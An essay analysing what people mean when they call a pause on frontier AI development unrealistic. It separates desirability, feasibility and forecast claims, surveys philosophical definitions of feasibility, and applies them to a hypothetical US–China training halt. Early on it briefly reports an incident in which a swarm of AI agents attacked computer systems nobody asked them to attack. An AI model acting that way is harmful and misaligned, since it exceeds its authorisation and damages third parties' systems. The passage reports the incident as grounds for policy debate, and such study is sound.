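# Desirability and Feasibility in Arguments about AI Safety Policy

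## Which different claims are made when an AI safety policy is called unrealistic?

AI safety policy consists of the laws, treaties and company commitments proposed or adopted to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Its most disputed proposals would slow or stop the development of more capable systems. These proposals became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, but the laboratories continued. The idea returned in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slower pace. The most common reply was again that a pause is unrealistic. People use "unrealistic" to make at least six different claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

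The case for slowing down starts from the worry that people may lose control of systems they do not understand. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, gives two reasons for alarm in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI now does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI, and in one recent incident a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. Others think a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible.

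Opponents of a pause object to losing the benefits of what would not get built. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, holds that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse than a moderate risk of catastrophe. On this view, a pause might well become permanent because investment is hard to restart once it loses momentum. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so a freeze on one would freeze both. Opponents also object to what enforcement would require. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak described a ban on training as "an exhaustive surveillance state".

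### The kinds of proposal

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI systems, during which people would keep using existing ones. Much depends on who halts.

A single company can pause on its own authority. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, say this could be done immediately but expect little from it, because it would mostly change which company leads. A country can act by law, and in 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill in the US Congress to stop the construction of data centers, the computing sites where companies train their models. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) criticises the bill from the left as a shortcut that would not bring AI under democratic control. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* calls pausing "bad policy and worse politics".

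A pause by all countries needs a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts one that would control the specialised chips AI needs and restrict research. It says that the political will for the full agreement does not exist today, so it proposes starting with transparency measures and building up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a milder treaty in which the NATO states and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke points out that such a cap is not a pause, because models would still improve through better data and algorithms.

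Under a conditional pause, a company or government continues development but commits to stop if stated danger signs appear or stated safeguards are missing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is looser than a conditional pause because he names no test. Anthropic also expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, but that condition concerns rivals' conduct rather than the danger.

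Transparency and audit rules let AI development continue while showing outsiders more of it. Amodei asks for laws that require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has similar content, including internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but none of it is legally binding (Kanchwala 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A waiting period is stricter than audits but less strict than a pause. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days in which a company may not use a much stronger new model to improve later models. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

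### Six claims in one word

Take the bare sentence "a pause is unrealistic". The speaker may mean any of these:

1. The result would be bad.
2. Nobody could bring a pause about.
3. Nobody will adopt one.
4. A weaker version would pass instead.
5. Asking for one would provoke backlash.
6. Supporting one in public would cost the speaker credibility.

The claim that a policy's results would be bad is a *desirability claim*, which is about how good or bad the results would be if people carried out the policy as described. Amodei's judgement of the 2023 proposals is purely of this kind. He writes that pausing "made little sense back then" because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. This point would hold even if every government had been able and eager to pause in 2023 and voters had supported it. The relevant evidence is about how much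 safety researchers can learn from existing models, how much harm delaying medicines would do, and whether investment returns after a halt. Some of this involves predicting what would follow a pause, but not whether anyone would adopt one.

The claim that nobody could bring about a pause is a *feasibility claim*, which concerns what some agent could achieve if it seriously tried. The useful evidence comes from engineers and the history of arms control. Favaro and Clark note that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, though they do not think verification is impossible in principle. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War nuclear treaties, which governments did manage to negotiate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers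 how inspectors might check what researchers are working on. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) says that governments can stop AI if they target the chips.

The most exact answer comes from a mathematical model of a leading power and a follower. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that the two can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either of them gains from cooperating. However, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier faster and faster, leaving the other side less and less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement holds through month 18.9. That number depends on the example's assumptions, but knowing what a pause would cost and how long it could last is far more useful than knowing only whether it is possible.

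Governments can adopt policies that they cannot carry out. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, dozens of states renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Few people would call that aim bad, but the states had no means of making one another comply. If "nobody will" means that nobody will carry a pause through, then it follows from "nobody can", but the reverse does not hold.

The claim that nobody will adopt a pause is a *forecast*, a claim about how likely adoption is, not about whether anyone could manage it. The one-company pause shows the difference, because any laboratory could stop tomorrow. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) recounts how the White House science adviser told the laboratories that they were free to stop if they thought their products dangerous. All of them kept building. Forecasts rest on votes, polls, official statements and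 the record of similar measures. One example of such evidence is The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Another is TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, which reports that China called the American slowdown proposals a "Cold War tactic". Both are evidence of what the two governments meant to do that autumn, but not much evidence of what they could do.

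The fourth claim is that campaigners for a pause would get only a *partial pause*, one that leaves out countries, activities or enforcement that they think necessary. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing and on companies' safety commitments, is hopeful about a strong moratorium but describes a pause by executive order, with spotty enforcement and a good chance that the next president would overturn it, as bad. Evidence for or against the claim would come from what legislators have traded away from comparable bills. Even if the full version were good, workable and uncontroversial, a committee could drop its enforcement chapter to save money. This claim is incompatible with the forecast that nobody will adopt a pause of any kind, since it predicts that a weak one would be adopted.

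*Backlash* is opposition that an attempt or proposal causes and that leaves its supporters worse off than before. A proposal can be defeated without backlash, as when a bill dies unread in committee, and a law that passes can still cause it. For example, Congress could enact a sound and enforceable pause, and opponents could then win the next election by promising repeal and abolish existing audit rules along with the pause. Angry headlines are not enough to establish backlash, which requires knowing where supporters stood beforehand and having some idea of where they would have stood without the attempt.

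The last claim is that advocating the policy will damage the speaker's credibility with a particular audience. It may be true of a junior official but not of a retired professor. A pause could be good, achievable and popular with voters while the few committee staff a lobbyist needs regard anyone who mentions it as a crank. The claim could be tested by comparing how those listeners rate the speaker before and after they hear the proposal. The damage does not reliably grow with the boldness of the proposal. Amodei writes that Anthropic has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending rules to a company's own advantage) for advocating regulation well short of a pause.

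Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build AI safely. All three support "undesirable". The point about authoritarian states comes nearest to feasibility, but it describes the bad result of a pause that rivals ignore and does not show that they could not join one. Lifland replies that the United States should pause first, to buy time and to signal seriousness to China, and then try very hard for an international deal. If China proves determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Under that plan, the United States would find out whether a deal is feasible by trying to reach one.

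### Clare's case that a pause is bad politics

In an October 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) draws a lesson for pause campaigners from people who block new housing. The title first makes a tentative claim that a pause is desirable ("might be good policy"), which the post assumes without defending. "Bad politics" is vaguer, and readers need the post's argument to see what it means.

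Clare observes that NIMBYs (from "not in my back yard") do not say that they oppose houses. They ask for houses that are affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, and if no developer can satisfy them, nothing gets built. The Campaign to Protect Rural England helped to shape the English planning system in the 1940s, and planners now grant permission infrequently and often with onerous conditions. Clare uses this history as evidence for a forecast that campaigners who demand conditions will get further than campaigners who demand a halt. One success cannot establish that without a comparison with movements that openly demanded a halt. A reader replied under the post that the opponents of nuclear energy had done so.

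Clare then advises campaigners to ask governments for something like planning permission for new AI models, with safety audits, ethics reviews, public risk reports and compensation for people whose jobs automation takes. Clare's first reason is a forecast about persuasion, namely that a demand for safety is harder to argue against than a demand for a halt. The second is a claim about desirability. Licensing seems closer to what worried people want, because they value AI's benefits and would like companies to prove their systems safe first. This second reason fits poorly with the post's title, because if these people want proof of safety, licensing is better policy than a pause and not a concession to politics. Clare does not write that a pause is impossible, or that asking for one would leave campaigners worse off than before, so the post is not a source for either claim.

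In the first version of the post, Clare answers the objection that companies would struggle to meet such requirements with "Well, exactly." The rules there "ostensibly" aim at safety and may stop AI for a while, so the advice amounts to seeking a pause under another name. A day later, Clare cut "ostensibly" and added that the proposal was not about pausing AI. This changed the argument, though the list of rules stayed nearly the same. Showing that audits would not halt anything would seriously weaken the first argument but barely affect the second.

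American developers have since come to face something like Clare's planning permission. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes the Trump administration's control over the release of new frontier models as functionally equivalent to a licensing regime, without explicit authority from Congress. This is modest evidence for the forecast that approval rules are easier to get than a halt, but it isn't evidence that Clare's way of presenting such rules led to their adoption.

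### The Internet Governance Project's case that a moratorium is not viable

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replied in June 2026 to Anthropic's suggestion that the world should have the option of a pause. The reply repeats an argument the group had already published in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. The argument combines different kinds of claims, although its conclusion, that a global pause is not a viable solution, looks like a single claim about feasibility.

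| Step in the argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A moratorium works only if every government and every computing firm abides by it | Feasibility |
| Not all governments and firms want to pause | Forecast |
| The great powers would not trust one another enough to stop, or welcome inspection of their technology | Forecast |
| Each state and firm would have a strong incentive to defect | Forecast of conduct after signing, with a bearing on feasibility |
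| Governments that comply could not enforce the pause on a powerful one that refuses | Feasibility |
| A pause that did work would mean surveillance and control of computing worldwide | Desirability |

The first step is open to dispute. Anthropic's version of a pause needs the well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, which are far fewer than all the firms in the computer industry. Finke plans for an agreement that some weaker states never sign. On enforcement, Finke is closer to the Project and assumes that no signatory can shut down another's AI development. Signatories would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, and the disagreement is over whether that would be enough. In Gan's model, monitoring can outweigh the incentive to defect for a time.

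The surveillance objection would still apply even if every government came to support a pause, because it concerns what a working pause would be like. Milton Mueller, who directs the Project, doesn't separate the two kinds of objection in an earlier abstract, for *Rethinking AI Governance* (2025), which criticizes proposals that "either lack feasibility and/or entail extraordinary centralizations of power". An infeasible proposal needs a better mechanism, but one that would centralize power to that extent might need to be abandoned. In *The Myth of AGI*, Mueller also doubts the danger itself, attributing the fear of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every kind of task, to a set of fallacies. Anyone who agrees has little reason to want a pause, however easy it might be.

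The remaining step concerns who wants a pause. The Project concedes that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, not working out what needs to be done. It adds that if commitment means sharing data and losing competitive advantages, "it is unlikely to happen". This forecast is reasonable on the evidence of 2026, but it is a weaker claim than the verdict that a pause "just does not work". A government that could sign but refuses might choose differently later, and philosophers disagree about when such refusals make a policy infeasible.

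## What does it mean to say that a policy is feasible?

Public statements from Washington and Beijing in late 2026 showed that neither wanted a joint halt to AI development. Anyone who concludes from this that a halt is infeasible treats a government's unwillingness as a limit on what it can do. Philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate, and their definitions of feasibility differ mostly on this point. Southwood says in *The feasibility issue*, a survey of the debate, that the answer matters because people who ignore feasibility may repeat something like the failed Marxist experiments of the twentieth century, while people with mistaken ideas about it settle for less than they should.

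We can compare the definitions using a hypothetical treaty in which the United States and China pause training of AI models more capable than any existing model. They sign it by the end of 2028, and each inspects the other well enough to catch a large secret training run.

### An agent, an action and a time

The claim "a halt is feasible" doesn't specify who could bring the halt about, by what action, or within what period. *Understanding Political Feasibility* (Lawford-Smith, 2012) builds up a definition in stages that includes all three. The agent matters because, for example, a lone picker cannot save a harvest of grapes that will soon go bad, but a fruit-pickers' union can. The period matters because people can acquire abilities, so someone who speaks no Portuguese today can take a class and speak it later. In the final definition, an outcome is feasible if and only if some agent has,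 within the relevant period, an available action with a non-zero probability of producing it. *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, likewise treats feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and historical circumstances.

A policy can be feasible for one agent and infeasible for another. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans leave the country, but Australia can do very little to take them in, because he will not let them go. An American president could propose a halt tomorrow, and the Chinese leadership could accept or refuse it, while a campaign group in London can do none of these things. A lobbyist who has counted votes and calls a treaty infeasible may agree about every fact with a critic who calls it feasible because the Senate could ratify it, since the lobbyist is talking about what lobbyists can get and the critic about what senators can do.

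Accounts of feasibility also disagree about whether an outcome must last. Lawford-Smith holds that political recommendations specify a duration, explicitly or implicitly, so an arrangement that collapses too early was not feasible in the sense people meant. Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, disagrees, since one can balance a spinning top on its point even though a nudge will knock it over. Wiens regards stability as making an outcome more desirable. For the treaty, it is simplest to state the intended duration. In Gan's worked example, the two powers could sustain an eighteen-month halt but not a ten-year one.

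### Hard and soft constraints

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith propose two tests of feasibility, which *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin 2017) reproduces in full. The binary test sorts proposals into feasible and infeasible. It is feasible for an agent to bring about an outcome by some action, in a given context, only if no *hard constraint* prevents it. The scalar test ranks the feasible proposals. One outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable given the *soft constraints*, assuming the agent tries to bring it about.

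Lawford-Smith writes both tests as conditional probabilities. An outcome O is feasible in the binary sense if P(O | A) > 0 for some available action A. Its scalar feasibility is P(O | A), where A is now the best action available to anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best thing the United States could do is publicly offer mutual inspection, that China would then accept with probability 0.2, and that the resulting treaty would hold with probability 0.6. The scalar feasibility of the halt for the United States is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A threat of sanctions would do worse, but only the best action counts. The president is also unlikely to make the offer, but this doesn't lower the scalar feasibility.

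Hard constraints include logic and the laws of nature, which never change, as well as limits that hold only for now or only for some agents, such as a builder's maximum budget and workforce. Soft constraints make success less likely and can change over time. Lawford-Smith lists economic systems, entrenched institutions, culture, religion and other people's motives. An agent's own motives do not count, because being unwilling to do what one ought to do should not excuse an agent from blame. Chinese reluctance is therefore a soft constraint on what the United States can achieve, but it does not limit what is feasible for China itself.

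As Lawford-Smith concedes, the binary test rules out little, since few political proposals defy the laws of nature. Wiens cites the Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan, who said that 2017 was "not feasible" as the starting date for an African free-trade regime. Jonathan meant that conditions on the continent ruled the date out entirely. Wiens also thinks that there are hard limits to the money and institutional capacity that people can obtain, even if nobody knows exactly where they lie. Silva, in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, defends the pair of tests against four criticisms, one of which is that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false. Even if the border is blurred, the distinction is useful for the treaty, because persuasion can weaken a soft constraint but not a physical one.

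Verification is the most likely hard constraint on an enforceable halt. If inspectors had no way to detect a secret training run, an enforceable treaty would be infeasible however much both governments wanted one. Work from 2025 and 2026 does not find such a barrier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that would limit the scale of training, with inspectors checking compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners use them for. The paper argues that this would be technically sufficient if governments did it now, but warns that advances in AI could weaken it. Favaro and Clark are more cautious but also think verification is possible in principle. Research is harder to police than large training runs because developing a good idea takes very little hardware.

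On this evidence, verification is a constraint that might later rule the treaty out but does not yet. The evidence comes from designs and models, not from inspecting a state that was trying to cheat. Hamlin distinguishes between absolute and relative feasibility. Space flight was always physically possible, but it was infeasible relative to what people knew in 1900. The same may be true of an inspection method that nobody has yet perfected. If so, the treaty's value is a reason to fund the research.

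### Unwilling or unable

"Feasible" does not mean "likely", though some writers on basic income and immigration have understood it that way. Equating the two gives sensible answers in many cases. A person with no medical training is very unlikely to perform brain surgery successfully, and few people would call it feasible. But it also means that unwillingness to do something counts fully against its feasibility. The standard refutation comes from the philosopher David Estlund, quoted in Carey (2025), *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*. You could easily dance like a chicken in front of your boss, but you almost certainly never will. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, give a case in which the mistake would matter morally. A father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper instead of going to his daughter's hockey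 game. If unlikely meant infeasible, his laziness would make it infeasible for him to go.

Brennan and Southwood therefore define feasibility as a "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". The father meets this condition and the untrained surgeon does not. In Southwood's political examples, the Australian government could resettle refugees in Australia even though it is strongly disposed not to try, but it could not eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tried. Of all the definitions, this one most clearly distinguishes a claim that something is feasible from a forecast that it will happen.

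The weak point of Brennan and Southwood's definition is its reliance on trying. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water with harmless jellyfish in it. Phelps would easily save them if he tried, but there is no prospect that he will try. The definition implies that the rescue is feasible for him. Many people think that is wrong, although some philosophers accept it.

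Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, tries to distinguish being unwilling to act from being unable to. An agent is merely unwilling if some conceivable incentive would move her to act, even one that nobody could really offer, such as immortality or eternal beauty. Someone who cannot bring herself to go near a spider, but would do it for her child's happiness, was able to do it all along. By contrast, a person can be so exhausted that no incentive would keep her awake. Stemplowska adds a condition for moral refusals, because no incentive would induce a decent person to commit murder, yet she is capable of it. When an agent refuses on moral grounds, the test is whether an incentive would move her if she did not think the act wrong. *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020) states the view more simply and defends it against Estlund's version of the "if tried" test, which Stemplowska finds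 too permissive.

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood doubts that the line between being unable and being merely unwilling is principled. He asks why the test should take an agent's fears at face value but set her moral beliefs aside, and he suspects that people can fill in the test's details only by deciding beforehand which options are open. The worry also applies to governments. A leadership that refused a halt because it thought stopping would betray the nation would count as merely unwilling, while one that refused from an overwhelming fear that the other side would cheat might count as unable, even though the two refusals would look alike from outside.

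Wiens starts from resources. Economists draw a production possibility frontier, the boundary of what an economy can make with its present labour, materials and techniques. Wiens widens the idea to cover institutions, technology and motivation, and holds that an outcome is feasible only if people can reach it from their present stock of all these things, including whatever they can convert that stock into. The requirements have to be met together. A plan might need 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and 15 million dollars, and a government could be able to raise each amount separately but not all four at once. (Hamlin makes a similar point about actions: several may be possible one at a time and impossible in combination.)

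For the treaty, this is the most informative of the tests, because one resource can sometimes be used to produce another. Wiens observes that when the stakes are high and nobody can be sure that others will cooperate, even well-meaning agents may lack the motivation to cooperate, as seems to have happened to international economic cooperation between the world wars. Inspection technology could then supply the missing motivation. However, winning ten different lotteries in one day is also compatible with present resources, and nobody would call that feasible. Wiens accepts this and offers the test only as a necessary condition, so it can show that a treaty is infeasible but not that it is feasible.

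The oldest of these proposals, made by the philosopher Juha Räikkä in 1998, is that a feasible arrangement is one people can achieve without undue moral or practical cost. In David Miller's variant, the test is whether the action conflicts with the agent's own fundamental values. Much everyday talk fits this view, since a minister who calls open borders infeasible often means that the costs would be too high. But Southwood objects that one can always grant that something would be terribly costly and still ask whether it is infeasible. People are also right to keep considering a ruinous option when every alternative is worse. Southwood reports finding, with Matthew Lindauer, that people resist calling very costly things feasible, but that spelling out the costs can remove this resistance.

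Räikkä's definition builds a desirability claim into the meaning of "feasible", which makes some arguments harder to follow. Wiens gives the example of a society that could become more equal only by authoritarian means, where greater equality may be feasible but undesirable. The Internet Governance Project's objection that a working pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing is similar. It could show that a pause is infeasible on Räikkä's definition, but on Wiens's it is a reason not to want one, and someone could answer it by designing less intrusive inspections.

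### Each could act, but can they act together?

A treaty needs two governments, and what is feasible for each may not be feasible for both together. Stemplowska gives the example of everyone in the world who can touch their own nose doing so next Tuesday. Each person would succeed if they tried, so by Brennan and Southwood's test this would be highly feasible, more so than a football team carrying out a plan to score a goal. That is absurd, because billions of people have no way to decide together to do this, and most would never learn that anyone wanted them to.

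Stemplowska therefore adds a condition about knowledge. The people involved must be in a position to know how to do the thing, or at least that somebody needs their contribution, and the offer of the incentive must not itself give them this information. Suppose two people sit in separate rooms, each with a thousand numbered buttons, and a third person will live only if they press the same number. Either can press any button, but without communication, saving the life isn't feasible for them. Stemplowska says the same about a case of Estlund's, in which a surgeon and the colleague who would stitch the wound each go golfing whatever the other does, and their patient dies. Cutting without stitching would only make the death more painful, so neither has reason to stay behind alone. Stemplowska concludes that if they really could not communicate, the rescue was not feasible and neither did wrong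 by failing to operate. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it makes feasibility depend heavily on whether the parties can communicate.

The United States and China can talk to each other, and each is an agent with procedures for reaching decisions and carrying them out, but they have no procedure for deciding together. For Lawford-Smith, an unorganised collection of people is not an agent, but its members sometimes have the option of "collectivizing", or setting up a way to decide together. Whether they can do so depends on whether at least one other party is willing. Negotiating a treaty is an attempt to collectivize. Until it succeeds, Lawford-Smith would ask what is feasible for the United States, counting China's likely response among the soft constraints, and then ask the same for China.

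Southwood's survey identifies a problem with every way of handling such groups. If only agents can have feasible options, then claims about a group that is not an agent are all false, or else neither true nor false. Yet the most important questions in politics are often whether a divided collection of people could become a united one. Rewriting the claims as claims about individual members is no better, because each member may be able to do her part even though the members cannot work together. Also, not every outcome needs someone to produce it. Southwood suggests that democracy in Equatorial Guinea might come only through the gradual growth of institutions and social norms. A halt could conceivably come about in a similar way, if each country tightened its own rules in response to the other's until neither was training stronger models. Without inspections, though, it would not be the enforceable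 halt of the example.

### What people use the word for

In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood explains feasibility by what feasibility claims do, rather than by a formula. They settle which options are fit for deliberation. A person recovering from a surfing accident weighs enjoyment against danger when she decides whether to surf again. It would be odd for her to count feasibility as another reason in favour, because feasibility only settles whether there is anything to decide. Deliberating is an attempt to determine what one will do by deciding it. An action is therefore fit for deliberation only if nothing insurmountable keeps the agent from deciding to do it, from doing it, or from succeeding because of the decision. This account handles the counterexamples above. Winning the ten lotteries fails the test because no decision could make the wins happen, and the phobic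 swimmer's case fails because he cannot decide to go in. The chicken dance meets all three conditions.

Southwood applies the idea to groups, using the example of a US–China agreement on the South China Sea, where the disagreement may be intractable. If it is, the two countries have no prospect of a joint decision, so the agreement is not a fit object for their joint deliberation and is therefore infeasible. If the disagreement is severe but not intractable, the agreement is still an option.

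Critics can complain that this definition is empty, because it does not say how likely success must be or which impediments are insurmountable. Southwood partly accepts this but regards the openness as an advantage, since the required probability may vary with the stakes. Carey objects instead that people also use feasibility to choose among options already under consideration. Southwood had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that feasibility claims have one defining role. He denies, for instance, that they settle who deserves criticism, because we blame people for failing to do things that their own negligence had made infeasible. Carey answers that we blame them because at some earlier time it was feasible for them to act well. This seems right, and it means that the date in a feasibility claim also matters for blame. If two governments missed the period in which verification would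 work, critics in 2030 could fairly blame them for failing to do something that was no longer feasible.

Carey concludes that feasibility judgements have several functions and that each needs its own test. Southwood's test is suited to setting the agenda. Estlund's and Stemplowska's are suited to assigning blame, where it would be wrong to excuse people for not wanting to act. For prediction, the right test is plain likelihood. Activists who want to abolish the death penalty may know that voters respond to arguments about its cost and ignore appeals to human dignity. Voters could respond to dignity, and perhaps they deserve blame for not doing so, but activists who plan as if they will are wasting effort. Carey also finds a comparative use, in which "feasible" means sufficiently similar to something that has already worked elsewhere. Speakers therefore have to say which use they intend, and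 in public argument about AI they seldom do.

### The verdicts on a US–China halt

The table applies each test to the treaty as matters stood in late 2026.

| Test | What it asks about the treaty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No undue cost (Räikkä) | Are the inspections and lost benefits an acceptable price? | Depends on how bad one thinks uncontrolled AI would be |
| Simply likely | Will both governments sign and comply by the end of 2028? | Infeasible, on the autumn's statements |
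| Likely if tried (Brennan and Southwood) | Would a sustained attempt by both probably succeed? | Probably feasible for a short halt; doubtful for a long one |
| Binary and scalar (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith) | Does a hard constraint forbid it, and how likely is it if one government does its best? | Not ruled out, but low on the scale for either government alone |
| Present resources (Wiens) | Can the governments assemble inspectors, chip tracking, money and enough trust all at once? | Not shown to be infeasible |
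| Conceivable incentive (Stemplowska) | Would some imaginable reward or threat move both, given what they know? | Feasible, if the inspections work |
| Worth deliberating about (Southwood) | Could the two reach a joint decision that settles what happens? | Feasible unless their disagreement is intractable |
| Several functions (Carey) | Is the speaker setting an agenda, predicting, comparing or blaming? | Feasible for blame, infeasible for prediction |

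Most of the disagreement is over how to treat the two refusals. They are decisive if "feasible" means "likely". They are irrelevant if a government's refusal cannot limit its own options, and on Stemplowska's test they matter only if no threat or reward would change them. Some threat or reward very likely would. A leadership that expected to lose control of its own AI systems within the year would have a strong incentive to stop, and one can imagine worse threats.

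The rows for Wiens and Southwood depend on facts that nobody has yet established, so more philosophy will not settle them. Wiens's test requires an estimate of how much trust inspection can create, and Wiens doubts that anyone can confidently locate the frontier of the feasible, especially beyond the medium term. Southwood's test depends on whether the disagreement over AI is intractable or merely bitter. One autumn of hostile statements is weak evidence that it is intractable, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated nuclear treaties as declared enemies. The comparison is imperfect, because missiles were easier to count than training runs and the arms race, unlike AI, did not offer either side better medicines. It still counts in favour of keeping the treaty among the options. So does Southwood's warning that people who wrongly judge an option infeasible stop deliberating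 about it, and so are unlikely to discover the mistake.

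## Does infeasibility change what would be good, or only what to do?

Suppose a joint halt by the United States and China were infeasible by every test that philosophers have proposed, because no inspector could ever detect a secret training run. If both countries somehow kept to the halt anyway, it would still have the same results, so its infeasibility does not change whether it would be good. The claim that the two governments *ought* to halt is harder to assess, because saying that people ought to do something usually implies that they can. Most of the philosophical work on this problem concerns justice and responds to John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) developed principles for a just society under assumptions that no existing society meets.

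### Ideal and nonideal theory

Rawls called this kind of work *ideal theory*. It assumes that everyone does what justice requires and that conditions are favourable, so that the society is developed enough, economically and socially, to be just. *Nonideal theory* is about what to do when one or both assumptions fail. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls wrote that ideal theory supplies a long-term goal, and that nonideal theory looks for policies that would move a society toward it, usually in gradual steps. The policies must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

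A halt to AI development could fail one part of this test and pass the rest. It would be impermissible if enforcing it required a surveillance state, and ineffective if developers could easily hide their work. "Politically possible" is the vaguest part, since it is unclear whether a government's unwillingness makes a policy impossible or only unlikely.

Philosophers who argue about ideal theory are often arguing about different questions, and Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, distinguishes three. The first is what people owe when others do not do their part. The second is how far principles should take account of discouraging facts, such as human selfishness. The third is whether we need a picture of the perfect society or only a way of recognising improvements. Someone who dismisses a worldwide pause as "ideal theory" could therefore be making any of three objections, each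 needing a different answer: that the pause assumes universal compliance, that it ignores how governments behave, or that it sets a goal without saying how to reach it.

Valentini uses three cases to examine what people owe when others do not do their part. Sandra is rich and gives her fair share, the amount that would end poverty if everyone else gave theirs. Nobody else gives, so she helps only a handful of people. She could easily give far more, and many would say that she should. Hugh spends his fair share of five hours a week campaigning for reform. The campaign needs more people, not more hours from Hugh, so he may owe nothing extra. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but he would be alone, achieve nothing and make enemies, so perhaps he need not protest. Valentini concludes that no single rule covers such cases and that people should do what is reasonably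 within their power.

An AI company whose rivals ignore an agreed limit faces the same kind of choice. If it stops alone and its rivals take its place, it is in Jason's position. If it can easily publish safety research that every laboratory will use, it is more like Sandra and should perhaps do more than its share.

### Whether the best outcome has to come first

Rawls thought that ideal theory had to come first, because without it nonideal theory "lacks an objective". The economist Amartya Sen disagreed. We can tell which of two mountains is taller without knowing the height of the tallest mountain, and we can tell that ending racial discrimination makes a society more just, other things being equal, without describing a perfectly just society. A description of a perfectly just society also isn't enough to rank imperfect ones, because we would still need a measure of how far each falls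 short. Valentini reports that most of Rawls's defenders accept both points.

A. John Simmons used the same image to defend the long-term target. He wrote that it matters conclusively which of two lesser peaks is higher only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest one. A climber who takes the taller nearby hill may have to come back down to reach the highest peak. Suppose a senator must choose between a weak audit law and a one-year halt by American companies. The audit law might look better on next year's results but persuade the public that the problem is solved, so that Congress never returns to it. On Simmons's view, the senator cannot choose well without knowing where the country should end up.

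This shows that the senator must look further ahead than next year, but not that she must identify the best possible outcome. She can compare where each law would probably lead in ten years without knowing what would be best overall. People who have to act together have even less need for a shared goal. Someone who wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence and someone who wants a two-year slowdown can both vote for audits. Their disagreement starts to matter when a proposed law would rule out what one of them eventually wants.

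Charles Mills objected to ideal theory on different grounds in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). He argued that philosophers who begin by imagining a society without racial or sexual domination develop few concepts for describing the domination around them, and that this omission serves the people who benefit from that domination. The omitted facts are the ones a theory of justice most needs to address, so leaving them out is not a harmless simplification to correct later.

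Realistic assumptions can also hide wrongdoing. Valentini imagines that justice requires the rich to give away 60% of their income. A theorist who takes their selfishness as given might recommend 1%, because the rich would ignore anything higher. That recommendation may do more good, but a reader who saw only the 1% would not learn how badly the rich were behaving. Valentini follows Joseph Carens, who wrote about the ethics of migration, in choosing assumptions to suit the purpose. A theorist measuring how far a society falls short of justice should assume few facts about bad behaviour, but one writing a prescription that is meant to work has to assume many.

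### Why unlikely demands can still be valid

G. A. Cohen went further than Rawls in separating justice from facts. For Cohen, justice is one value among several and does not by itself tell anyone what to do. People reach what he called rules of regulation only after weighing justice against other values and considering what is feasible. A discovery about feasibility can therefore change those rules but not what justice is. Valentini objects that this view removes the special authority that makes people care about justice. If justice is only one consideration to weigh, and gives nobody a right to anything, it is hard to see why philosophers should give it so much attention.

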